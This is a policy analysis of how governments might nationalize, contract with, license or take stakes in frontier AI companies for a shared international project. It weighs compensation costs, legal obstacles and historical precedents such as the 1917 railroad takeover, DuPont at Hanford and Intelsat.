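At its closing price of $119.68 in early December (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise*, 2026), Anthropic was worth about $1.6 trillion or $2.2 trillion, depending on which of two share counts from press reports is used. The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion* (2026) implies about 18 billion shares at the November offering price of $83 (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) implies only about 13 billion at $97. The higher count probably includes shares that employees and others have a right to acquire, for which the government would also have to pay something.

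The price depends heavily on the date. The shares cost roughly $82 in late November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026), so the rise to $119.68 added about $680 billion to the price of the company in less than two weeks. The company's entry into stock indexes may explain part of the rise, because funds that track an index buy its members regardless of price. The public offering covered only about 6% of the company, so the government could argue that the share price overstates what anyone would pay for the whole company. Shareholders could reply that buyers of whole companies usually pay more than the market price.

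OpenAI is still private, so its valuation depends on what investors agreed to in its last funding round. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*, reports that the company first sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion.

SpaceX's AI business is the hardest of the three to value because its shares do not trade separately. SpaceX bought xAI in February at a valuation of $250 billion, according to PitchBook's *SpaceX x Cursor* (2026). In June the research firm Morningstar valued the AI division at about $170 billion, according to *Morningstar Values SpaceX at $780B, 48% Below Private Valuation Ahead of IPO*. An analyst quoted by Fortune (2026) attributed 71% of SpaceX's $2 trillion market value, or about $1.4 trillion, to xAI. The analyst thought investors were far too optimistic, but compensation follows the market, so SpaceX's lawyers would have reason to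 cite that figure.

The state would also inherit the companies' obligations. Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments in its November 2026 filing, mostly for computing and infrastructure. The table uses the higher share count for Anthropic, the February price for xAI and a defense budget of about $1 trillion, roughly the American level for fiscal 2026.

| Billions of dollars | Latest values | Values fall by half |
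|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2,160 | 1,080 |
| OpenAI | 1,250 | 625 |
| SpaceX's AI business | 250 | 125 |
| Compensation | 3,660 | 1,830 |
| Anthropic's spending commitments | 895 | 895 |
| Total | 4,555 | 2,725 |
| Years of defense spending | 4.6 | 2.7 |

The first total would be about $3.9 trillion using the lowest estimates for Anthropic and xAI, and about $5.7 trillion using the highest. OpenAI's obligations would add to this. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*, reports that OpenAI was aiming to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030, but that is a target and some of it may not be binding.

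If share values fell by half, the total cost would fall by only 40%, because the commitments would stay the same. A slump that made the shares cheap would also leave fewer customers to help pay for the computing power.

The government would owe compensation almost immediately, and if it borrowed $3.66 trillion at 4%, it would pay about $146 billion a year in interest. The commitments would come due over many years. They are for computing power that a shared project would largely need anyway, and revenue from customers would cover some of them. Investors have also already factored the commitments into the share price. The total of compensation and commitments therefore measures how much money the government would have to find or guarantee, and its eventual loss could be much smaller if the business did well.

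A government could try to take the models and leave the commitments with the old company. In 1918 the US government requisitioned a steelmaker's entire output of steel plate for the year, and a customer, Omnia, lost a valuable contract to buy some of it. The Supreme Court denied Omnia compensation because the government had taken the steel but not the contract. Courts might likewise deny compensation to cloud companies that lost Anthropic as a customer. But the state project would then have no computers to run the models on.

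### Google and Meta

Google's and Meta's AI businesses are parts of much larger companies, so they have no market price of their own, and the government would have to separate them from the rest. When the government takes part of a property, it must also compensate the owner for any value the rest loses. Google uses its models in search, advertising and cloud services. If losing its AI lab lowered the value of its $4 trillion parent company by a tenth, the claim could reach $400 billion, regardless of what the lab would sell for on its own.

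Taking a copy of the models would cost less than taking the whole lab, because Google could keep using them in its products. But in a merged project, Google would also have to stop training new models. The government might owe nothing for that restriction if it counted as regulation, as the government would argue, but Google would argue that it was part of the taking. Google DeepMind also has its headquarters in London, and the American power to take property doesn't reach assets in Britain. A project that included Britain would need the British government to act as well.

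### Foreign shareholders

The buyers of Anthropic's shares in November included TSMC Partners, part of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, and Dina reports that investors from the United Arab Emirates were leading OpenAI's latest round. They would be due market value, as American owners would, and investment treaties also protect some foreign investors. These treaties usually allow a state to expropriate foreign property only for a public purpose, without discrimination and with prompt payment of market value. Many let the investor take the state to international arbitration without first suing in its courts.

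The United States has no modern investment treaty with Taiwan or the Emirates. Its trade agreement with Singapore, whose state fund GIC has invested in Anthropic, protects investments and allows arbitration. Japan's SoftBank, a large shareholder in OpenAI, could ask its government to act under a 1953 treaty with the United States, which sends disputes between the two states to the International Court of Justice. The United States brought such a case against Italy after the mayor of Palermo requisitioned a factory owned by the American company Raytheon. It lost in 1989, partly because the Italian company that ran the factory had already been close to insolvency.

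These treaties would probably add little to the cost if Congress paid full market value, since they require about the same amount. They would matter more if Congress tried to pay less, because foreign owners could then have a second forum for their claims that American owners lack. The United States could invoke the security exceptions in many of its treaties, and no investor is known to have won an arbitration award against it. An investor could also try to move its shares to a company in a country with a better treaty, but arbitrators have rejected claims by investors who did this once the dispute was foreseeable. If the investors' home countries were joining the shared project, the governments could settle all such claims in the pooling agreement.

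### What the money does not buy

Buying Anthropic would give the state the company's leases but not the machines it rents. EconoTimes describes Anthropic as more reliant on rented cloud capacity than OpenAI, which more often buys chips and servers directly. The government could keep renting the chips, but to own them it would have to compensate Amazon, Google and others, a cost the estimate leaves out.

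The state would pay for Anthropic's customer base, but those customers could leave after the takeover. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year. If a quarter of that business left, the government would lose $17 billion a year in revenue. It could not recover the loss from the former shareholders, because the court would have based their compensation on the company's value on the day of the taking. Foreign businesses might leave first, since some would not want to send their data to a service run by the American state. An international project that gave other countries a say might keep more of them.

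Employees are also free to leave. The Thirteenth Amendment forbids forced labor, and American courts do not order people to carry out employment contracts. Much of a frontier company's success depends on practical know-how that nobody has written down, such as which experiments failed and why, or how to rescue a failing training run. A statute could give the state every document the company owns, but the state would still lack most of this know-how if the employees left.

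### Would a seized company fall behind?

Hallard, who worked for a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab, argues in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that coercion would destroy what the government wanted. The argument assumes that a determined government can overcome the legal obstacles.

In Hallard's invented scenario, the government forces Anthropic to retrain Claude without its built-in refusals. Staff comply, but they stop working late and document everything to protect themselves, and the work takes twice as long as usual. Three or four senior people then leave within a month, and the company has to reorganize the teams that depended on them. The departures lead investors to price in political risk, which makes it harder to raise money for computing contracts the company has already signed. The government provides guarantees and asks for board seats and classified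 work in return. Security clearances then divide the staff and slow their work, customers move to better products, and the government ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

Several parts of this argument are plausible. California doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining competitors, and many top researchers are already so rich that a higher salary means little to them. OpenAI nearly collapsed in November 2023 when most of its staff threatened to leave, which supports Hallard's point about the danger of a sudden walkout. Hallard also points out that Meta spent heavily to recruit researchers from its rivals but didn't regain a place among the leaders. This suggests that teams are hard to rebuild, whether a company or a state is paying.

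The financial part of the argument applies less to full nationalization, because a state that bought the whole company would not need investors and could guarantee the computing contracts from the first day. In Hallard's scenario, a government applies pressure for months without taking responsibility for the result, so the scenario may be a better argument against prolonged threats than against a quick purchase.

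A government would also have ways to keep employees, and the most useful might be pay that depends on staying. Full compensation for the shares employees already own would make many of them rich at once and remove a reason to keep working. But many also have shares that they will receive only if they stay for more years. The government could replace those shares with cash paid on the same schedule. Someone due $12 million in shares over three years would instead receive $4 million in cash for each year they stayed.

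If staff needed security clearances, secrecy laws could stop those who left from using their knowledge at another company. But clearance takes time, and Hallard notes that a meaningful share of staff at frontier labs are on visas or have dual citizenship. A strictly American clearance system would push some of them out. In a shared project, partner countries could vet their own citizens, which would keep many of these people but weaken secrecy somewhat.

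A ban on rival work would do the most to answer Hallard. A researcher who leaves a nationalized Anthropic can join OpenAI or Google, unless the state has taken over every American frontier lab and forbidden anyone else to train such models. Researchers have fewer places to go as more countries join. A broad merger is therefore less likely to lose researchers to rivals than the seizure of one company, although it costs far more. Even then, researchers could retire, move to a country outside the agreement or put in less effort.

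Hallard concedes that this protection may not last, because the companies are trying to automate their own research. A lab that depended on 15 executives and its own AI systems would be much easier to control than one that depended on 200 irreplaceable researchers. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to more than $6.6 million in a year. Much of that increase must come from higher demand, so it is weak evidence that the researchers have become replaceable. Hallard suggests that a government could wait until automation makes them so. But Anthropic was worth $965 billion in May and about twice that in December, so waiting could be very expensive.

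### The railroads, 1917–1920

The United States has taken over an entire industry before. In December 1917, when war traffic had badly congested the railroads, President Woodrow Wilson used a 1916 law to put most of them under federal control. The companies kept ownership of their railroads. In March 1918, Congress set the rent at each railroad's average annual operating income for the three years ending in June 1917, and required the government to return the property in about the same condition. The rent for the whole network came to roughly $900 million a year.

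The new Railroad Administration shared freight cars and terminals among companies that had been competitors, and traffic moved better. It also raised wages considerably while coal and other supplies became more expensive. It raised freight rates by about a quarter in 1918 but kept them at that level in 1919 as costs continued to climb. By the time the government returned the railroads in March 1920, it had lost roughly $1.1 billion, more than 1% of a year's national output.

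The rent formula would not work for a frontier company. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was nearly $4.6 billion in 2025 and $11.5 billion in a single quarter of 2026. A three-year average would miss nearly all of that growth, and since the company lost money in its early years, its rent would be zero or less. No court would call that just compensation for a company that investors value at $2 trillion. The government might also have to cover losses it caused. After it seized the Pewee coal mine during a wartime strike, the Supreme Court made it pay $2,241.26 for the losses added by the government's management.

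Temporary control would still be cheaper at first than buying the companies outright. But pooling would give partner states Anthropic's weights and methods, and the government could not reverse that disclosure the way it could return the railroads. It would therefore owe compensation for the permanent loss of secrecy as well as the rent.

Railroad workers behaved very differently from the staff in Hallard's scenario. They got better pay and shorter hours under federal control, and in 1919 their unions campaigned to make public ownership permanent. Workers who disliked the government had no sizable private railroad to move to, which fits the argument for taking over a whole industry at once. But engine drivers were easier to replace than leading researchers are, and a railroad remained useful even if it improved slowly for two years.

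### Buying companies that investors have abandoned

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, propose in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026) that the US wait for the price to fall before nationalizing the two companies. They argue that the companies might never be profitable, because models are expensive to train, lose their value within months and compete with free ones that are only a little worse. If the companies fail, Schneier and Sanders think the state should keep the people and products that make them useful to the public.

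Schneier and Sanders would split each company in two. Research and product development would become something like a national laboratory, supervised by Congress. Data centers would become regulated utilities, like water or electricity suppliers, with local or regional owners. They expect public ownership to produce more open models without advertising, and to save energy because the labs would stop duplicating one another's training runs. They would not give investors a generous payout, and would pay staff on civil service scales.

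Buying a bankrupt company's assets is legally much easier than seizing a company. The government can bid like anyone else, and shareholders are paid last from the proceeds, so they might receive nothing. When Britain nationalized the failed bank Northern Rock in 2008, the law required the valuer to assume that the bank had no state support. The valuer found the shares worthless, and the European Court of Human Rights rejected the shareholders' complaint.

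Rolls-Royce is also an encouraging British example of what can follow nationalization. The company collapsed in 1971 because of the cost of developing a new jet engine. The government bought the engine business, engineers came out of retirement to finish the engine, and the company was one of the world's leading engine makers when the state sold it in 1987. However, its engineers had few other places in Britain to do such work, and a new jet engine stays competitive for much longer than an AI model.

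Investors are still backing both companies. Anthropic's stock market launch, three months after the essay, was the largest in history. OpenAI is in a weaker position. It sought up to $30 billion but raised $11 billion, and EconoTimes reports that its annualized revenue stayed at about $50 billion from September to November. If either company did fail, other AI companies might be in trouble too, which would make researchers less likely to leave.

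But Google and Meta can fund AI research from their advertising revenue, and they would probably survive a crash that bankrupted OpenAI. Federal pay scales mostly stop a little under $200,000 a year, and Schneier and Sanders accept that staff who want more can go elsewhere. If Google and Meta were still hiring, the state could lose many of the scientists whose talent was its main reason for saving the company.

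## Could contracts or equity stakes replace nationalization?

A shared project could probably get much of what it needs without anyone buying a frontier company. A government can buy computing time and the use of models by contract, and it can stop dangerous training by requiring a licence. Model weights are harder to secure. A company may agree to sell a copy, but a state can count on having weights to share only if it owns the site where a contractor trains the model, or has enough say in a joint company that trains it.

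### Buying time and access

An ordinary purchase interferes least with a company. The Pentagon's 2025 agreement with Anthropic was a purchase of this kind, and a government could also buy hours on a company's chips or research on a chosen problem. A priority clause in the contract would put the government's orders ahead of other customers'. The Defense Production Act (DPA) also lets the American government demand this priority without the company's agreement. If the contract permits foreign users, the government can let a joint laboratory use what it has bought.

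Under a contract, the company takes part willingly, which matters because its staff can resign. But its commitment lasts only as long as the contract. Federal procurement law generally limits multi-year contracts to five years, Congress has to keep appropriating the money, and the government normally reserves the right to cancel at any time. The company can also decline to renew.

### DuPont's one-dollar contract

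A government gets more control if it owns the machines. In a government-owned, contractor-operated arrangement, the state owns a facility and a private firm runs it under contract. The United States made the plutonium for its first atomic bombs this way, at Hanford in Washington State. In late 1942 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, asked the chemical company DuPont to design, build and operate the plant.

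DuPont's executives doubted that the process would work. They also remembered the 1930s, when critics had called the company a "merchant of death" for its profits in the First World War. They accepted, but on unusual terms, which a contract with a frontier company could adapt:

| Issue | DuPont at Hanford | A frontier company at a state-owned site |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | All costs plus a fee of one dollar | Costs plus a fee that can compete with commercial work |
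| Risk | The government covered losses and accident claims | The government covers harm from models trained at the site |
| Inventions | Patents went to the government | Weights and code produced at the site go to the government |
| Exit | DuPont would leave after the war | A handover period, with staff free to join the next operator |

DuPont left in 1946 and General Electric took over the plant. Groves later recalled that government auditors asked DuPont to return 33 cents of its one-dollar fee because the contract had ended early.

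The government could replace DuPont because it owned the plant and the designs. A frontier company would bring unpublished methods from its commercial work, and if the contract let it keep them secret, the government would own the model but only the company could train its successor. The contract would therefore have to set a price for the methods too. It should also specify patent rights, because since 1980 American law and policy have often let contractors keep patents on publicly funded inventions, with a licence for the government, although agencies may ask for further rights where an international agreement requires them.

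Nobody could have written DuPont's most valuable contribution into a contract. The project's physicists had designed the reactor with about 1,500 tubes for uranium fuel, and DuPont's cautious engineers left room for some 500 more. When the first reactor started up in September 1944, a by-product of the reaction absorbed so many neutrons that the reactor shut down. The extra tubes held enough additional fuel to keep it running. An AI company that ran a government site reluctantly could follow every instruction and never offer that kind of help.

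DuPont also had no plutonium business to lose. OpenAI and Anthropic already sell the product that a government would want from them, so they would not accept a one-dollar fee. The government would also have to pay for the chips, and the Genesis Mission's starting budget would be too small to train the world's strongest model.

### Permission for rivals to cooperate

Section 708 of the DPA could already give companies the antitrust permission that Brundage thought a shared project would need. It lets the president approve voluntary agreements among companies when a threat to national defense justifies them. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would serve the purpose. Officials supervise the meetings and keep a record. A company later sued under American antitrust law can use the agreement as a defense if it stayed within the terms. An agreement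 lasts up to five years unless the government renews it.

Shipping companies have used section 708 to promise the military a share of their capacity. Under the Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement, the Pentagon can call up their ships in stages as a crisis worsens. By the final stage, each participating company commits at least half of its American-flagged capacity. In return, the companies get preference for military cargo in peacetime. AI companies could similarly promise computing power in exchange for government contracts.

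The sharing could extend abroad. American oil companies have an antitrust defense similar to section 708's, under a different law, when they help the International Energy Agency share oil among member countries in an emergency. But section 708 gives no protection against European competition law, so a project with European members would need a matching exemption there. Section 708 also can't force anyone to join. It suits Brundage's joint safety testing, and perhaps the early steps of his ratchet, because the companies want to cooperate and mainly need legal protection.

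### Licences

A licensing requirement binds companies that would never volunteer. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, by the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield, describes how such a requirement could develop. Companies would start by notifying the government of large training runs. Later they would have to submit risk assessments, and eventually regulators might have to approve each run in advance. A company that refused would lose the right to accumulate large numbers of advanced chips, which would be a stronger threat than a fine.

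Such a system would let a state show its partners that it was keeping a promise to halt training. Auditors could, for example, send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to respond in time might be in use for a secret training run. Auditors could run this check without seeing anyone's data.

Governments could attach other conditions to a licence, such as access for foreign safety testers. If they demanded a tenth of a company's computing power or a copy of its weights, the company would argue that the government was taking its property rather than regulating it, as the raisin growers successfully argued in 2015.

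### Washington becomes a shareholder

In August 2025 the American government took 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel for about $8.9 billion, most of it from grants that Intel was already due to receive under the CHIPS Act of 2022. The government got no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It also got the right to buy another 5% at a fixed price if Intel gave up majority ownership of its factories, which gives Intel a reason to keep its majority.

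The government's stake in Intel did well as an investment. Intel's shares had risen nearly 400% by July 2026, amid a broad rally in chip stocks, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, estimated that the government held stakes of some kind in roughly 20 companies by June 2026, according to Lichtenberg's *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (2026).

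The Pentagon's stakes have a weaker legal basis. The department took a 15% stake in the mining company MP Materials in 2025 and announced a $1 billion investment in a missile-engine business of the defense contractor L3Harris in January 2026. *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes* (Press 2026) concludes that these purchases are probably unlawful. The White House had asked Congress for explicit authority to make them, but Congress did not grant it and the Pentagon went ahead anyway.

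Officials have pointed to two existing laws. One is Title III of the DPA, which lets the president "make provision" for purchases of industrial resources and for developing production. The Pentagon could argue that buying shares develops production by supplying capital. Press replies that Title III lists loans, grants, purchases and subsidies, and that the power to acquire property belonged to the requisition title, which has lapsed. To spend more than $50 million, the president must also make formal findings and get approval from Congress, unless he waives these steps. He has not disclosed any findings or a waiver.

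The other law created the Industrial Base Fund, which supports defense suppliers. In 2025, Congress gave the fund billions of dollars for "investments", a word that could easily cover shares. But in December 2025, Congress listed the forms the fund's payments may take, and the list does not include share purchases. A defense bill that the Senate had passed by September 2026 would give a different Pentagon office clear authority to buy stakes, but limit their size and the industries involved.

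Companies that receive government money rarely sue over it, so courts may take a long time to settle the question. Competitors that lose military contracts to a company the Pentagon partly owns may have a better chance of being allowed to sue. If they won, the government might have to unwind its investment, and a foreign partner that had relied on the stake would lose the influence it expected to gain.

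### Half for the public, or 5%

In June 2026 U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public own half of every large American AI business. His bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would impose a one-time tax on companies with more than $200 million a year in AI sales, paid in newly issued shares of every class until the government held 50%. Companies like Google would have to separate their AI operations from their other businesses within 90 days. Sanders's office estimated in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund could pay everyone in the country more than $1,000 a year.

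The bill defines AI businesses to include data centers and chips, so it would cover the owners of computing power as well as the companies that train models. A seven-member commission would vote the shares and choose directors, who could put public safety or workers' welfare ahead of profit regardless of what company law normally requires.

The commission would have great influence but would be badly placed to pool AI development. With a stake of exactly 50%, it could block a shareholder vote but could not win one alone. Only a company that underpaid the tax would have to hand over more, up to 60%. The bill also forbids the commission to use its votes to coordinate competing companies, so it could not vote OpenAI and Anthropic into a merged project. A separated AI company could not enter a joint venture with anyone outside the AI business, which might rule out one with an international laboratory.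 Because the president could remove commissioners only for misconduct or neglect, he could not promise another country how they would vote.

Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, although President Trump had already said that he liked the idea of the public becoming a partner in AI companies. According to *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* (Mueller, 2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put shares in the companies into the government's new investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a national investment fund. Executives at Microsoft and Meta were unenthusiastic.

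In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of its shares, on the understanding that every leading American developer would do the same. OpenAI had raised the idea of a government stake with the administration the year before. The shares would go into a fund modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a dividend. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* put the stake's value at about $42.6 billion. At the $1.25 trillion valuation of OpenAI's latest funding round, it would be worth $62.5 billion.

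The talks were still "conceptual" in July, according to The Decoder, and the plan might need an act of Congress. No deal had become public by early December. The two sides would also have to agree on voting rights. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation owns 26% of the company and has legal control. The two sides might have to renegotiate the foundation's powers to make room for the government, according to The Next Web (2026).

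### What a shareholder can promise

A shareholder owns part of a company, but the company owns its weights, chips and contracts. A government with a 5% stake couldn't give another country a copy of OpenAI's latest model, just as an Intel shareholder can't take chips from a factory.

The government could pledge income from its stake to a shared project, but perhaps not much for years. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Mueller he expected no normal dividends from AI companies "for a very long time". The government could sell its shares instead. If it got the full $62.5 billion for 5% of OpenAI, it could pay for about fifteen months of computing at the company's 2026 budget. That would help the project, but the government could borrow the same sum without first becoming a shareholder.

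A small stake also brings few votes. At Anthropic, 5% of the Class A shares would carry only about 2.5% of the votes on most matters, because the founders' single share has a fixed majority. A majority stake would let a government choose directors who could approve transferring the model, but the government still couldn't simply order the company to give it away. Under Delaware law, a controlling shareholder that has the company do business with the shareholder's own projects generally has to treat the other owners fairly. If the government's project paid nothing for the model's weights, those owners would sue. Congress could override that rule, as Sanders's bill does in part, but would then probably face claims for compensation.

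Ownership might even make a government's promise to halt training less believable. If the government held half of every American AI company, a halt would reduce the value of its fund and the payments that voters expected from it. Other countries might reasonably wonder whether the government would keep its promise.

### Vetoes and joint companies

A golden share is a special voting share that gives a government a veto without a large financial stake. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the American government received one that lets it block plant closures and the movement of production abroad. Britain kept one in Rolls-Royce after selling the company in 1987.

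A golden share in a frontier company could require the company to get government consent before moving its weights abroad or starting a training run above a certain size. Washington could then promise other states a halt to training at that company without passing a general licensing law. But it couldn't use a veto to make engineers build something or deliver it to a foreign laboratory. The company would also have to agree to issue the share, unless a statute required it or the government already had bargaining power. Nippon Steel accepted a golden share because it needed government approval to buy U.S. Steel.

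In a joint company, the government and one or more frontier companies would create a new firm and agree in advance what each would contribute. The United States did something similar with Comsat, its satellite company of the 1960s. Partner states could own shares too, and the joint company would own the weights of any model it trained. The hard part would be getting the frontier companies to contribute their best work. If Anthropic contributed chips and a few dozen engineers but kept its newest methods for Claude, the joint company's models could end up a generation behind Anthropic's.

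### Control that grows without a purchase

Under soft nationalization, the state gains control over a company through rules, contracts and pressure, without a change of owner. One argument that this is the most likely future for American AI is that the United States wants to keep its military and technological lead, so as AI becomes more important to that lead, officials will want more say over who builds it, who uses it and how well companies protect it. They could begin by requiring reports and placing liaison officers inside companies. Later they might approve customers and large training runs, and eventually choose directors or executives, as the government did at the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008.

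Officials could take only as much control as they needed at the time. Outright nationalization would cost far more, interrupt the competition that many policymakers credit for the American lead, and break with decades of preference for private enterprise. On this view, the government would take ownership only as a last resort.

Several events of 2026 fit the prediction, and none required the government to own shares in the companies. In June Trump asked companies to submit advanced models for a voluntary 30-day review before release, and the government put export controls on Anthropic's newest models. Axios reported that in July the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely.

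But the measures serve national security, and an administration that takes more control of AI companies for that reason may be less willing to share AI with anyone. Export controls in particular keep models away from foreigners, including possible partners. Pressure can also fail, as it did when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's ultimatum and sued. The argument for soft nationalization is convincing about supervising companies and stopping dangerous work, but it gives little reason to think Washington could use the same measures to collect companies' weights and methods for an international project.

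### A partnership that companies join for profit

Belfield's plan for a US-led partnership with allies and companies would reward companies for joining instead of pressuring them. He thinks nationalization is very unlikely, partly because the government has little recent experience of it. The partnership would offer companies profit from what it develops, and governments would help pay for it and secure land, permits and electricity.

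His template is the F-35 fighter, which Lockheed Martin builds with subcontractors from several allied countries. The allies joined in three tiers, and those that paid more got more of the technology, a better chance of winning contracts and earlier deliveries. In the AI version, members would order the next generation of chips in advance, build a cluster in the United States and train one frontier model as a pilot. If that worked, they would pay for larger ones and later bring in the remaining private and national projects. Washington would make the main decisions, and allies could object or leave.

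Belfield ranks this partnership above both a private project and a purely national one on safety and legitimacy, second to the national project on security, and last on feasibility. He offers these untested rankings as a contribution to a debate. The plan also becomes less voluntary over time. In its fourth phase, chipmakers might temporarily sell their best chips only to the partnership, and companies that preferred to stay out would then have trouble competing.

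The financial case has weakened since he made it in 2024. He expected frontier clusters to become so expensive that even the largest companies would be risking their future on one, which would make public money attractive. Companies have since paid for their clusters mostly without government partners. They might still want government help with electricity and security against foreign spies, or a government guarantee if investors lost confidence. Allies also have some bargaining power, because the Netherlands makes the machines that print advanced chips and Taiwan makes most of the chips.

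The F-35 program also shows how little a paying partner may receive. In 2009 the United States said it would withhold the aircraft's software source code from all its partners, so Britain, the largest foreign contributor, bought planes whose code it could not freely change. Turkey had paid about $1.4 billion when the United States expelled it from the program in 2019 for buying a Russian air-defense system. An AI partnership like this would probably let allies use the models while the weights stayed in American data centers.

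### What each instrument lets a state pledge

The table shows what a government could promise its partners under each arrangement. "Money" means only funds that the arrangement itself brings in, since any government can pledge money from its budget.

| Instrument | Money | Computing time | Model access | Weights | Halt to training | Staff | Who can revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase or priority contract | No | Yes, for the term | Yes, if foreign users may share it | Only if the company sells a copy | Only if the company agrees | Hours of support | The government; Congress, by withholding money; the company, at expiry |
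| State-owned, contractor-operated site | No | Yes | Yes, for models trained there | Yes, for models trained there | At that site only | The contractor's, while they stay | The state that owns it; the contractor, after notice |
| Section 708 agreement | No | What members volunteer | What members volunteer | Unlikely | While members keep to it | Staff on loan | Any member; the government |
| Licence | Fees only | A small reserve at most | Yes, for testers | Doubtful without payment | Yes | No | The regulator, Congress or a court |
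| Minority stake | Dividends or sale proceeds | No | No | No | No | No | The government, by selling |
| Special voting share | No | No | No | Can only block a transfer | Yes, if the veto covers training | No | The government, by giving up the share |
| Joint company | A share of profits | What its owners contribute | Yes, for its own models | Yes, for its own models | Its own training only | Its own employees | Its owners, under their agreement |

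A government could combine several of these measures. Licensing every company would let it offer its partners a halt to private training, a state-owned site would let it share model weights, and a purchase contract would let it provide access to the best commercial models in the meantime. Each measure would need its own legal basis and funding, but together they would come close to a merged project without the government owning a frontier company.

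### A contract for a tenth of a company's computing

Suppose the United States and two allies want computing power for a joint laboratory. The United States signs a five-year contract for 10% of a frontier company's total computing capacity each year, at cost. The company starts with the equivalent of 2 million H100 chips and an annual computing bill of $50 billion. Its capacity doubles every year, but its bill rises by only 50% a year because each unit of computing gets cheaper.

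| Year | Company's capacity (H100-equivalents) | Laboratory's tenth | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 million | 200,000 | $5.0 billion |
| 2 | 4 million | 400,000 | $7.5 billion |
| 3 | 8 million | 800,000 | $11.3 billion |
| 4 | 16 million | 1.6 million | $16.9 billion |
| 5 | 32 million | 3.2 million | $25.3 billion |

The total is about $66 billion, or $22 billion for each of the three countries. Setting the laboratory's share as a percentage of the company's capacity protects them, because a fixed 200,000 H100-equivalents every year would be only 0.6% of that capacity by the end of the contract. The company gets a reliable customer and gives up no secrets. If it rents its chips, its cloud suppliers must also agree to the arrangement.

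The contract works well as long as the laboratory wants to run its own experiments or use the company's models. But in the third year, Washington restricts foreign access to the company's newest model, as it did with Anthropic's in 2026. The two allies now want the weights so that nobody can cut them off again. The contract gives them no right to the weights, because they bought time on the machines and the company trained its model using the other 90% of that time.

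The laboratory could train a model itself and give every member a copy. But if the company uses half of its remaining capacity for research, it would have 45% of the total for research, compared with the laboratory's 10%. If the laboratory's capacity doubles every year, it would need a little over two years to match the company's current research capacity. It would also have to work out the company's unpublished methods for itself, so the delay would probably be longer.

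The allies could ask to buy a copy of the weights, but by then the company would know how badly they wanted it, and Washington would have to approve the export. They would have done better to negotiate an option to buy one before signing, together with an American promise to allow the transfer. If the company expected to lose $100 billion in sales once the allies had its weights, and saw a 30% chance that they would ask for them, it would want at least $30 billion for the option, almost half the price of all the computing.

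A sealed copy might cost much less. The company would install its model in allied data centers, on chips designed to run it without revealing the weights. The allies could keep using that version if the company or Washington cut off the online service. They couldn't easily build on it, though, and it would soon be out of date. The company would still worry that a government with years to study the hardware in its own building might eventually extract the weights.

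## How did earlier shared projects deal with private owners?

In the 1960s and 1970s, Western governments set up two shared projects in technologies that companies hoped to sell. Intelsat ran communications satellites, and Urenco enriches uranium for power stations. Both included private companies, and neither required a government to buy out a large existing business. In 1946, by contrast, the United States had made atomic energy a state monopoly and stopped sharing the technology with Britain, its closest partner.

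### AT&T's satellite and NASA's rockets

In 1960 AT&T ran most of the American telephone network and handled almost all of the country's overseas calls. That year it asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to launch an experimental satellite, which it planned to follow quickly with a commercial system. The request surprised the government, which had no policy on such satellites, as the historian David Whalen recounts in *Communications Satellites*. In 1962 AT&T's Telstar satellite relayed live television.

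Accounts differ on who developed satellite communications technology. The research group Forethought's report *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) credits the Defense Department and NASA with much of the early work. Whalen's *The Origins of Satellite Communications 1945-1965* concludes that AT&T and Hughes Aircraft developed most of it privately. But the government controlled the rockets, so AT&T had to pay NASA to launch Telstar, a satellite it had built itself.

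The Kennedy administration did not want AT&T to build the world's satellite system alone. The administration hoped to win friends in developing countries during the Cold War, but most telephone traffic ran between the United States and Europe, and AT&T's design needed many satellites and expensive ground stations. The State Department also wanted to lead the talks with foreign governments, which AT&T had traditionally handled itself. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission describes the law that followed as "aimed squarely at AT&T".

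### The fight in Congress

Congress had three plans to choose from in early 1962. The FCC and Senator Robert Kerr of Oklahoma wanted the international telephone and telegraph carriers to own the system. Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee wanted the government to own it. The administration proposed a new private company whose shares anyone could buy, an idea that came from Nicholas Katzenbach, a Justice Department lawyer. In Seavey's *Interview with Nicholas Katzenbach* (1985), he said that Kefauver's bill was a good proposal but had no chance of passing. He thought the carriers' bill gave away too much, because government rockets and research had made the system possible.

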